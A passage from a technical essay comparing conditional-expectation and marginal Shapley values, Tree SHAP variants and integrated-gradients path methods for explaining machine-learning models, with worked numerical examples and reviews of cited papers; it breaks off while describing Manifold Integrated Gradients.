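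The largest difference in the table is between methods that ignore dependence between features and methods that model it. On the abalone data, whose measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, even the Gaussian method removes most of the error. TabPFN improves on the autoencoder by 3 or 4 per cent. On all eight abalone features, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder almost 12 hours, though TabPFN ran on a GPU and the autoencoder on a CPU.

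TabPFN's lead on the diabetes data means little, because the model being explained was linear and separate linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds. The best TabPFN settings took over 12 minutes to reach 0.125.

For the wine data, the explained model was a random forest, whose output jumps where its trees split. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression on such models. That is fair for the income data but understates the gap on wine, where TabPFN scored between 0.129 and 0.145, compared with 0.071 for random forest regression. TabPFN's worst setting did no better than ignoring dependence. Its only advantage on wine was speed, since it took at most half an hour and the forests took more than nine hours.

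The reported running times on the income data were three days for TabPFN and 35 days for the tree-based alternative. The three-day TabPFN version averages eight predictions. A version that uses only one prediction took about 11 hours and scored practically the same.

TabPFN has built-in handling of missing values, so one shortcut is to give it the complete table once and mark the absent features as missing in the new rows. This did badly, and one version had an error of 0.449 on the diabetes data, more than twice the error from ignoring dependence. Olsen and Christensen think the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN rarely had whole columns missing. If they are right, the estimator failed because its inputs were unlike its training data, which is also why mixed inputs are risky.

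In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, where the true Shapley values were known, the Gaussian and related methods were the most accurate, as expected when their assumption is correct. They became notably less accurate when the features had a skewed distribution instead. A user with real data doesn't know the true values, so they have to choose an estimator by its prediction error or by trusting an assumption.

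According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the shapr package offers a broad range of conditional estimators but no confidence intervals with proven coverage. The paper provides such intervals for a feature's importance over a whole population, but not for the attributions for a single prediction.

### Path-dependent Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree ensembles, has two versions. The interventional version computes marginal Shapley values exactly. The path-dependent version was meant to compute conditional expectations from the tree alone, without a sampler or a surrogate, but in general it produces neither conditional-expectation nor marginal Shapley values.

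*Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) describes the rule. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a feature in $S$, it follows the explicand's branch. At a split on a feature outside $S$, it takes both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training data that went each way.

The algorithm can give the wrong expectation for the 20 people in the earlier table. Suppose a tree splits on smoking and then on inactivity, with the four predicted risks at its leaves. If we know only that a person smokes, the algorithm follows the smokers' branch and averages over inactivity. It gets $0.8\times30+0.2\times25=29$, which is correct. If we know only that a person is inactive, the algorithm weights each smoking branch by one half, because half of all 20 people smoke, and follows the inactive branch on both sides. It gets $\tfrac12\times30+\tfrac12\times15=22.5$. The correct value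 is $0.8\times30+0.2\times15=27$, because 80 per cent of inactive people smoke.

The algorithm fixes the weights for smoking before it uses the fact that the person is inactive. This fault occurs even though the tree's counts describe these 20 people completely. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) describes it as a missing division by the probability of the condition. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls it the path dependency problem, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) found a large bias in simulations.

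A tree that splits on inactivity first makes the opposite mistake. It gets 27 for inactivity, which is correct, and 27.5 instead of 29 for smoking. Both trees give every person the same prediction, but the attributions differ:

| Method | Smoking | Inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-expectation Shapley | 6 | 4 |
| Marginal Shapley | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on smoking first | 8.25 | 1.75 |
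| Path-dependent, tree splits on inactivity first | 5.25 | 4.75 |

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and are almost equally good by the usual splitting criteria, yet the algorithm ranks their features differently. In an example from *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution changes sign between two equivalent trees. Conditional-expectation and marginal Shapley give equivalent trees the same attributions, because they depend on the function the tree computes and not on how the tree is built.

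On the drug data, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* found that path-dependent Tree SHAP roughly followed the marginal attributions but gave more credit to the most predictive feature and somewhat less to the others. Trees tend to split on the most predictive feature first, and the tree that splits on smoking first has the same pattern.

### How hard exact computation is

Even with a perfect conditional distribution, computing Shapley values directly requires adding up the contributions of $2^d$ coalitions. Some models allow a shortcut, and Marzouk and colleagues studied which ones can be handled in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found such a method.

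Baseline and marginal Shapley can be computed in polynomial time for single decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number, and linear regression. Conditional-expectation Shapley is NP-hard for the same models when the distribution is a table of data. If all features are independent, it equals marginal Shapley and so also takes polynomial time.

In all these cases, $v(S)$ for one coalition is easy to compute in one pass through the table. The difficulty is in summing over coalitions. Marginal Shapley is an average of baseline Shapley values, so a program can handle each row of the table separately, and for a tree there is a fast way to do this. Row matching divides by the number of matching rows, which depends on the whole table and changes with the coalition, so the calculation can't be split by row.

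Conditional-expectation Shapley no longer has this disadvantage when the model is hard to analyze. Baseline Shapley needs only one baseline and no distribution, but it is still hard to compute exactly for the neural networks that Marzouk and colleagues studied and for tree ensembles that classify by voting.

These results are about computing exact values in the worst case. A program can instead estimate the values by sampling orders of the features, and the sampling error shrinks as it draws more orders. Drawing more orders doesn't reduce the error from a poor conditional estimator, because every order uses the same faulty values of $v(S)$.

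## Should a feature that the model never uses receive credit?

Conditional-expectation Shapley can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, even when the values are computed exactly. In the thermometer example, the ignored thermometer received half the credit. Some researchers consider this a disqualifying error, while others see it as a reason to use the method.

### Credit for a dummy feature

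Sundararajan and Najmi show how large this credit can be. Their model is $f(x,y)=y^2$, which ignores $x$, and their data contain three kinds of row:

| Share of the data | $x$ | $y$ | $f=y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| just under half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| just under half | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is very close to 2.5. The explicand is the rare row, (5, 5). No other row has a 5 in either column, so either feature alone identifies it, and $v(\{x\})=v(\{y\})=v(\{x,y\})=25$. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference of 22.5, so each gets 11.25 when averaged over the two orders. Marginal Shapley gives 0 to $x$ and 22.5 to $y$.

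For the explicand (1, 1), conditional-expectation Shapley gives $x$ almost no credit. Knowing that $x=1$ rules out only the rare row, so the expected output stays at about 2.5, and $y$ gets the whole difference of −1.5. An ignored feature gets credit only when its value carries information about features that the model uses and that are not yet in the coalition.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that giving credit to unused features could mislead a fairness analysis. Suppose the law forbids a model from using a certain feature, and the model doesn't use it. The feature may still get a large attribution, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

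The attributions can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is $f=100x+y$ and the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising $y$ always raises the output, but the attribution to $y$ falls from about 16.1 for the explicand (1, 0) to −7.9 for (1, 1). In these data $y=0$ occurs only when $x=1$, which adds 100 to the output, so knowing that $y=0$ raises the expected output.

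### Linearity and the choice of players

Linearity means that a feature's attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of its attributions for each model. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that conditional-expectation Shapley lacks this property too. They add a second model, $f_2=x$, to the first, $y^2$. When $y^2$ is explained as a function of $y$ alone, $y$ gets an attribution of 22.5. They count $y$'s attribution for the second model as 0 because that model doesn't contain $y$. The combined model, $y^2+x$, outputs 30 for the explicand and 3.5 on average. Each feature gets half the difference, so $y$ gets 13.25 instead of the 22.5 that linearity requires.

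But this comparison changes the set of players, from one in each separate model to two in the combined model. If both features are players in every model, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The sums always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The example therefore shows that the attributions depend on which features one lists as players, not that linearity fails. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for an average of two small decision trees on the diabetes data. Exact values computed with the same data and the same players would satisfy linearity, so the list of players presumably differed between the trees.

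### Three requirements that conflict

When features duplicate each other, an attribution method that uses only realistic inputs must give up efficiency to give ignored features zero credit (the dummy property). Such a method satisfies agreement, which means that two models with the same outputs on all possible data get the same attributions, and duplicated features make agreement incompatible with having both the dummy property and efficiency.

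If $X_1=X_2$ always, the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ agree on all the data. Feature 2 is a dummy in $f$ and feature 1 is a dummy in $g$, so each gets zero in that model. If models that agree on all the data must have the same attributions, feature 1 also gets zero in $f$, so both attributions for $f$ are zero. This contradicts efficiency, which requires them to sum to 1/2 for the thermometer explicand (1, 1) when the average output is 1/2.

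The proof doesn't use Shapley's formula, so it applies to every attribution method. Integrated gradients, baseline Shapley and marginal Shapley don't satisfy agreement, which is why their attributions changed with $c$ in the thermometer model. Conditional-expectation Shapley doesn't satisfy the dummy requirement.

One could also give up efficiency, using conditional expectations and scoring each feature only by what it adds after all the others, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. This score is zero for any feature the model ignores, and it depends only on the model's outputs on realistic inputs. Both thermometers score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. That is sensible if the question is which thermometer one could do without, but it leaves the difference of 1/2 unexplained.

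*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* comes close to this argument. It shows that conditional-expectation Shapley gives the same explanation to any two models that agree on the data, and that marginal Shapley does not. Together with the example by Janzing and colleagues, in which the model ignores a feature, this result implies a conflict between giving such models the same explanation and giving an ignored feature no credit.

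The proof relies on one feature duplicating another. If every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring, two continuous models that agree on all possible data also agree on every mixed input, and marginal Shapley then meets all three requirements. (This helps less in practice, since a finite data set may contain hardly any of the rarer combinations.) Conditional-expectation Shapley continues to credit ignored features even then. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

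$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\bigr).$$

The formula holds for normally distributed features, among others. If the model ignores the first feature, $\beta_1=0$ and the formula reduces to $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\rho=0.8$, $\beta_2=10$ and the explicand (2, 0), the only feature the model uses is at its average, so the prediction is average too. Yet the ignored feature gets 8 and the used one gets −8. Conditional-expectation Shapley thus breaks the dummy requirement in many cases where the conflict doesn't make this unavoidable.

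### The case for intervening on the inputs

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal Shapley with a causal argument, which has three premises:

1. A person who asks for an explanation wants to know which inputs are responsible for the output. This is a question about causes.
2. The causal system in question is the computer program. An applicant's real income differs from the number somebody enters in the income field. Whatever causes what in the outside world, the entered numbers cause the output.
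3. To hold a coalition at its explicand values is to intervene on those entries. The intervention doesn't affect the other entries, so they keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that $v(S)$ should be the average output when one sets the entries in $S$ and leaves the others alone. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal inference,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr],$$

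which is the value function of marginal Shapley.

In the earlier table of 20 people, the average predicted risk is 27 per cent among those observed to be inactive, but 22.5 per cent if someone sets the inactivity entry to "yes" in every record. The 4.5-point difference comes from smoking, and Janzing and colleagues object to crediting it to inactivity.

On this view, SHAP's marginal approximation was the right choice all along, and researchers who "improve" it make the explanations worse.

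The first two premises are hard to dispute if the aim is to audit a program. Defenders of the conditional version can reject the third, because $v(S)$ can also mean the expected output after learning the features in $S$, and learning a value differs from setting it. Even if all three premises hold, they establish only which question to ask. Intervening still means running the program on records such as (1, 0) in the thermometer example, and its output on them may be arbitrary.

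Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models. They simulated normally distributed data with three and with ten features, drew random coefficients, set some to zero and repeated each test 1,000 times. For another 1,000 runs they used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data, each time predicting one randomly chosen measurement from three others. They took $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct attribution, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. They report that marginal Shapley came closer to it than conditional-expectation Shapley did.

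These tests can't settle the dispute. In a linear model, adding feature $j$ to any coalition changes the marginal $v$ by exactly $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, so the "correct" attribution is the marginal Shapley value itself, and marginal Shapley could be wrong only through sampling error. The tests measure how far the conditional values are from the marginal ones, and nobody disputes that this difference can be large.

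### The case for tracking information

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* takes the opposite view, that an explanation should reflect the information a feature carries, whether or not the model uses that feature. For example, a model that doesn't have sex as an input can still treat men and women differently if it uses marital status, occupation and other features that reveal a person's sex.

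The paper reports an experiment on 1994 US census data. The researchers trained a neural network on 13 features of about 49,000 people to predict, with 85 per cent accuracy, whether each person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. A second version was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the first for 98.5 per cent of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value of sex in the second version was zero, but conditional-expectation Shapley explained the two versions similarly.

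The zero fits a network whose output doesn't change when only the sex entry changes. But the two networks make nearly the same predictions, so any difference in how the first treats men and women mostly remains in the second. The zero therefore doesn't prove equal treatment.

Conditional-expectation Shapley avoids this mistake but is an indirect way to look for unequal treatment. The difference $v(\{\text{sex}\})-v(\varnothing)$ already compares the average prediction for people of one sex with the average for everyone. The Shapley value mixes this comparison with many others in which some of the remaining features are known.

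The second experiment used the random forest that predicted LSD use. The researchers trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of its ten features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data.

There is a theoretical reason for this. If a model outputs the true probability of the outcome $y$ given all the features, then averaging its output over people who share the known features gives the true probability given those features alone:

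$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=P(y\mid x_S).$$

For a perfect model, conditional-expectation Shapley measures how well each feature predicts the outcome. A critic can object that any other perfect model would get the same attributions, however it reached its predictions, so they describe the data rather than the model. If the model is inaccurate, the attributions reflect a mixture of its errors and the relations among the features.

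### Redundant features

Kumar and colleagues show that an explanation that tracks information depends on which features are listed. Suppose we add a third column to the table of 20 people, and it always equals the inactivity column. The model doesn't use the new column, so no prediction changes.

With two columns, the conditional attributions were 6 for smoking and 4 for inactivity. With three, smoking comes first in a third of all orders and adds 9 points. In the other two-thirds it comes after at least one of the inactivity columns and adds 3. Its attribution is therefore

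$$\phi_{\text{smoking}}=\tfrac13\times9+\tfrac23\times3=5,$$

and the two inactivity columns get 2.5 each. Inactivity gains a point in total and smoking loses one, because of a column that contains no new information.

With $k$ identical inactivity columns, smoking gets a credit of $(9+3k)/(k+1)$. Nine columns reduce this credit to 3.6, and it approaches 3 as $k$ grows. Someone could therefore make smoking look less important by adding more of these columns to the explanation.

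Marginal Shapley gives zero credit to every copy the model ignores and leaves the other attributions unchanged. Its attributions change only if the developer retrains the model and the new model splits the effect of inactivity among the copies.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this matters for fairness audits. If a sensitive feature has an exact non-sensitive proxy, two audits of effectively the same model can give different results under the conditional value function, depending on whether they count the proxy as a player. The marginal value function avoids this problem but needs the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two a catch-22.

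### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues for using marginal Shapley to understand a particular model and conditional-expectation Shapley to learn about relationships in the data.

They first reproduce the disagreement on health survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal Shapley gave BMI no credit because the model didn't use it. When they included BMI among the features sharing credit, conditional-expectation Shapley gave it some, and the other features became less important. They suggest that such credit could reveal a model's reliance on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

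Chen and colleagues use a loan decision as their example of explaining a model. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and an attribution to a feature that the model ignores doesn't help with that. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default (the scale on which logistic regression is linear) fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

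That result was practically guaranteed. On a linear scale, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking can produce a faster fall. The test does show that the conditional ranking can be a poor guide to changing this model's output, but not that applicants could make the changes. For example, a change might require an applicant to become younger. For baseline Shapley, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

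To compare how well the two methods find causal genes, Chen and colleagues took measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes are closely correlated, a Lasso tends to keep only some of them, and these need not be the ones that cause the response. Conditional-expectation Shapley spreads the credit over the whole group, including those the Lasso dropped. At every cutoff, the top of its ranking contained more of the 40 causal genes than the top of the marginal Shapley ranking.

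An Elastic Net is a regression that tends to divide weight among correlated features instead of selecting one. Its marginal Shapley values recovered the causal genes about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

So even in an example chosen to favour conditional-expectation Shapley, using a different model made it unnecessary. This evidence comes only from linear models and a simulated response. Chen and colleagues also think explaining the model is the right aim in most applications, so they leave a narrower role for conditional-expectation Shapley.

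### Adding causal knowledge

Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* that both marginal and conditional-expectation Shapley leave out how the features affect one another. Their example is a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is in the coalition. Marginal Shapley draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, which ignores the effect of education on seniority. Conditional-expectation Shapley draws them from people with the same education, who may also differ in age from the rest of the workforce, even though getting a degree doesn't change a person's age.

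Their preferred method, do-Shapley, also defines $v(S)$ by an intervention, but it intervenes on the person rather than on the inputs to a program. In the salary example, setting a person's education changes their seniority but not their age. Jung and others had proposed the method earlier.

The table of 20 people shows how much the causal assumptions matter. Suppose smoking makes people inactive and nothing else links the two. Setting smoking to "yes" then changes how many people are inactive, so $v(\{\text{smoking}\})=29$, as in the conditional calculation. Setting inactivity to "yes" doesn't change who smokes, so $v(\{\text{inactivity}\})=22.5$, as in the marginal one. The other possible explanations of the correlation give different attributions for the same model and data:

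| Assumed cause of the correlation | Smoking | Inactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking makes people inactive | 8.25 | 1.75 |
| Inactivity makes people smoke | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| A third factor causes both | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Under do-Shapley, a feature that the model ignores can get credit only if it affects a feature that the model uses. If a model predicts salary from seniority alone, education could get credit if it affects seniority, but not if the two are merely correlated. This is a reasonable compromise between the two camps, provided that we know which features affect which.

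However, it doesn't remove unrealistic inputs. The last row of the table equals marginal Shapley, and the same is true of the two thermometers because the room's temperature causes both readings. Setting one reading doesn't stop the other from varying, so the model again receives impossible pairs. Parafita and colleagues assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, so their theory doesn't cover thermometers that always match.

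Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2019, keep the conditional expectations but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If smoking causes inactivity, smoking always comes first, and the attributions are 9 and 1. If the causation runs the other way, they are 3 and 7.

Averaging these two answers gives 6 and 4, the conditional-expectation Shapley values. Rozenfeld argues from this identity that conditional-expectation Shapley treats smoking as the cause of inactivity in one half of the calculation and as its effect in the other. He concludes that the method mistakes correlation for causation and is fundamentally flawed, while marginal Shapley's problems with unfamiliar inputs are practical ones that better data or better extrapolation can partly solve.

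The identity is just Shapley's average over the two possible orders. It shows that the method makes a causal error if $v(S)$ is meant to describe an intervention, but using $v(S)$ to describe what a known feature reveals involves no causal claim. Not all of marginal Shapley's problems are practical. When two features are always equal, more data from the same source cannot show what the model should do when they differ.

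Asymmetric values also solve only part of the redundancy problem. Kumar and colleagues note that a copy that comes after its original gets zero, and they state that the other attributions are then the same as without the copy. This isn't true in general if all permitted orders count equally. If the copy of the inactivity column must come after the original, three orders remain. Smoking comes first in one of them, so it gets $(9+3+3)/3=5$ instead of 6. The statement does hold if one also fixes the order of smoking and inactivity.

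All these methods need causal knowledge that few users have. According to Parafita and colleagues, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues (2020) require only a partial causal order, whereas do-Shapley requires a complete causal graph. Earlier work on do-Shapley derived and estimated a separate formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues made the method more practical by training a single causal model of the data and using it for every coalition. In a simulation with 100 features, they explained one case with 1,000 sampled feature orders in about 21 minutes. They acknowledge that the results are sensitive to errors in the graph.

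### What it means for a feature to be irrelevant

Recent statistical work treats the dispute as one between different definitions of irrelevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several. A feature is functionally irrelevant if it is a dummy feature, marginally irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome on its own, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information once all the other features are known.

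These definitions give different answers for the thermometer model $f=x_1$ when the outcome is the model's output. The model uses only the first thermometer, so the first is functionally relevant and the second is functionally irrelevant. The second is still informative on its own, and the first is conditionally irrelevant because its value can be determined from the second reading.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance are equivalent if the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the features and each feature can still vary when the others are fixed. Perfectly matched thermometers violate the last condition.

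They also warn against benchmarking methods that target different definitions. This warning applies to the linear tests by Janzing and colleagues and to the loan experiment, which both scored conditional-expectation Shapley against a quantity that marginal Shapley equals by definition.

Fairness rules differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the predictions unchanged. A rule that only forbids a model from using the attribute is a functional requirement. The second census network could satisfy such a rule and still violate demographic parity, so a marginal Shapley value of zero for sex would not be evidence that the network satisfies demographic parity. Nor would a non-zero conditional Shapley value be evidence that the network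 uses sex.

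## Can the integration path be kept close to the data?

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the explicand, but many other paths between them are possible. Researchers have designed a few to pass through realistic inputs, but most of the paths they have designed are meant instead to avoid the large gradients that make attribution maps noisy.

### Attributions along a curved path

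Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any smooth path with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$. A path method gives feature $i$ the attribution

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\gamma_i'(\alpha)$ is the rate at which feature $i$ changes at that point of the path. On the straight line this rate is always $x_i-x_i'$, and the formula becomes IG. By the same chain-rule argument as for IG, the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ whatever shape the path has.

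A curved path can satisfy rules that the straight line breaks. If every possible input satisfies $x_3=x_1x_2$, the explicand is (1, 2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), then every point strictly between the ends of the straight line is impossible. The curve $(\alpha,\,2\alpha,\,2\alpha^2)$ satisfies the rule everywhere. Its halfway point is (0.5, 1, 0.5), while the line's is (0.5, 1, 1). For the model $f=x_1x_3$, the attributions are 1, 0 and 1 along the straight line and 2/3, 0 and 4/3 along the curve, adding up to 2 in both cases.

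Here we can work out the realistic path from the rule. Nobody has such a rule for photographs, so a program has to learn the path from data or use an approximation.

### What only the straight line provides

A feature's attribution depends on when the path changes that feature. Take $f=x_1x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (1, 1). A path that raises $x_1$ first attributes the whole output to $x_2$, because the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to rise. The opposite order attributes the whole output to $x_1$, although the model treats the two features identically.

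Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out by requiring attributions to preserve symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the model's output, and the two have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the explicand, they must get equal attributions. According to their theorem, IG is the only path method with this property.

The theorem covers only methods that use a single path. Janzing and colleagues restate a related result, due to Friedman, that a method is a weighted average of path methods if it is complete and linear, assigns zero to dummy features, and gives the same attributions to models with identical outputs. Baseline Shapley is one such average, taken over the paths along the edges of the box, and it also preserves symmetry.

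Even among single-path methods, IG is unique only under an extra assumption. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) rigorously proved that IG is complete and preserves symmetry, and re-examined the uniqueness claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gave a counterexample to a stronger version of that claim. Its path is straight except in two mirror-image cases: from (1, 0) to (2, 1) it goes through (2, 0), and from (0, 1) to (1, 2) it goes through (0, 2). This method isn't IG, but it preserves symmetry, even in an extended sense that covers features with unequal values. Requiring the path to have the same shape for every pair of start and end points would exclude it.

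Sundararajan and Najmi instead use proportionality to single out IG. In their example, $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), IG attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, in proportion to their values. A path that raises $x_1$ first gives 125 and 91, although a unit of either feature has the same effect on the model.

A path that departs from the straight line loses these guarantees. That may be acceptable, since both conditions concern even treatment of the features, not whether the inputs are realistic.

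### Paths designed to avoid artifacts and noise

Blur IG, which Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan proposed in 2020, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel. The intermediate images are fairly realistic, since people take photographs out of focus and blurring adds no new objects or edges. A sequence of blurred images is an ordinary path through image space, so the pixel attributions still sum to the difference between the sharp image's score and the blurred one's, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's statement that they are no longer additive in the original pixels.

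Guided IG, the method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, lets the model choose the path:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting with the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their explicand values, select the 10 per cent with the smallest gradients in absolute value.
3. Move only those pixels towards the explicand, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its attribution.
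4. Repeat until every pixel matches the explicand.

The method changes pixels with large gradients later, often after their gradients have shrunk. In the closed-loop test, where every pixel should get an attribution of zero, this cut the mean squared error by a factor of 3.6 to 5.2 across the three networks.

The images on this path are probably less realistic than those on IG's, because some pixels have already reached their final values while others are still black, much as in baseline Shapley's mixed inputs. Kapishnikov and colleagues recognize the risk of leaving the data distribution and propose anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through.

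Anchors made little difference to Guided IG on ImageNet but a large difference on retinal scans. The scores here measure agreement with regions marked by people. On the ImageNet network where IG scored 0.655, Guided IG scored 0.712 without anchors and 0.696 with 20. On the scans, IG scored 0.833 and Guided IG scored 0.863 with 20 anchors. Without anchors, Guided IG scored only 0.619 on the scans, below the 0.643 of an edge detector that ignores the network. Unrealistic images along the path could explain that failure, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from other effects of straying far from the straight-line path.

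Sarpong and Commey write that Guided IG loses symmetry, but Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it keeps it. Interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal gradients, so the proof works if tied pixels move together. A program that cuts off at exactly 10 per cent could separate them. Guided IG more clearly loses linearity, because the sum of two models will generally have a different path from either one.

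*IG2* (2024) also derives its path from the model, but uses the opposite strategy of moving pixels in proportion to their gradients, so that the path follows steep directions and avoids the flat stretches where the output has saturated.

Geodesic IG, by Salek and Enguehard, integrates along a geodesic, which is the shortest path under a measure of length derived here from the model's derivatives. Steps count as longer where the model's output changes steeply, so the path tends to bend around those regions. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes two ways of approximating this path: a search for the shortest route through a graph that links neighbouring points, and a sampling procedure. If the graph's points are real data, the path will stay near them, but only as a by-product.

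FRInGe replaces the baseline image with a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability. It computes a geodesic from the model's actual prediction to this uniform one, then changes the explicand in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow this geodesic. For example, with two classes and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the halfway target is about (0.72, 0.28). Limits on step size and a preference for smooth images keep the changes moderate. Completeness holds relative to the final image, for which the model's prediction may not be exactly uniform.

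On six ImageNet networks, Martino and Tschiatschek report the clearest improvement on a score called Magnitude Aligned Scoring, and only competitive results on the more common tests. The early images on the path should be realistic because the path starts from the explicand, but the later ones need not be. A photograph with small, unnatural changes can make a classifier undecided, and the smoothness terms discourage such changes without ruling them out.

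Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line and average IG over many baselines drawn from it. They prove that, for baselines drawn uniformly, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by $\alpha$, the fraction of the way from the original baseline to the input, so the images closest to that baseline, usually the least realistic, get the least weight. However, the attributions now sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output along the line. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the first fifth of the path and then stays flat, that average is 0.9 and the attributions sum to only 0.1.

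The method cuts the variance from gradient noise to a third, but the proof assumes that the noise at different points of the path is uncorrelated. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it is correlated in image networks. The numerical tests by Kamalov and colleagues don't address this, because they used functions of three variables with artificial noise.

Spectral IG is the most successful of these methods on the usual tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, treat the difference between explicand and baseline as a matrix and split it by singular value decomposition:

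$$x-x'=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge0.$$

Components with a large $\sigma_i$ hold the broad structure of the image, and those with a small $\sigma_i$ hold fine texture and noise. Component $i$ starts to fade in at

$$s_i=(1-\omega)\Bigl(1-\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\Bigr)$$

and is complete at $s_i+\omega$. With their setting of $\omega=0.4$, the largest component fades in between $\alpha=0$ and 0.4, one half as large between 0.3 and 0.7, and the smallest ones between about 0.6 and 1. Setting $\omega=1$ gives back IG.

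The method keeps completeness and the dummy property. It also treats rotated or mirrored images consistently if the model does. This is weaker than IG's symmetry, because two equally bright pixels can brighten at different points on the path and so get different attributions even if the model treats them alike.

The intermediate images look coarse and streaky. Kim and colleagues chose them to suppress noisy gradients and did not require them to resemble photographs. The method's advantage also seems specific to images. In a pilot study on text, it came close to IG's results only when $\omega$ was large, which makes it nearly the same as IG.

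### Following a learned manifold

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, aim directly at realistic images. They use a variational autoencoder, the same kind of model that can draw samples for conditional-expectation Shapley. Here its decoder, $g$, produces images. The path is built as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the explicand as points $z_0$ and $z_T$.
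2. Place intermediate points $z_1,\dots,z_{T-1}$ evenly on the straight line between them.
3. Shift the intermediate points by gradient descent to reduce $\frac T2\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert g(z_{i+1})-g(z_i)\rVert^2$.
4. Integrate the classifier's gradients along the decoded images.

Step 3 shortens the route through the decoded images and spreads the change evenly along it. An earlier method, Enhanced Integrated Gradients (EIG), omits this step and uses the straight line between the encoded points.

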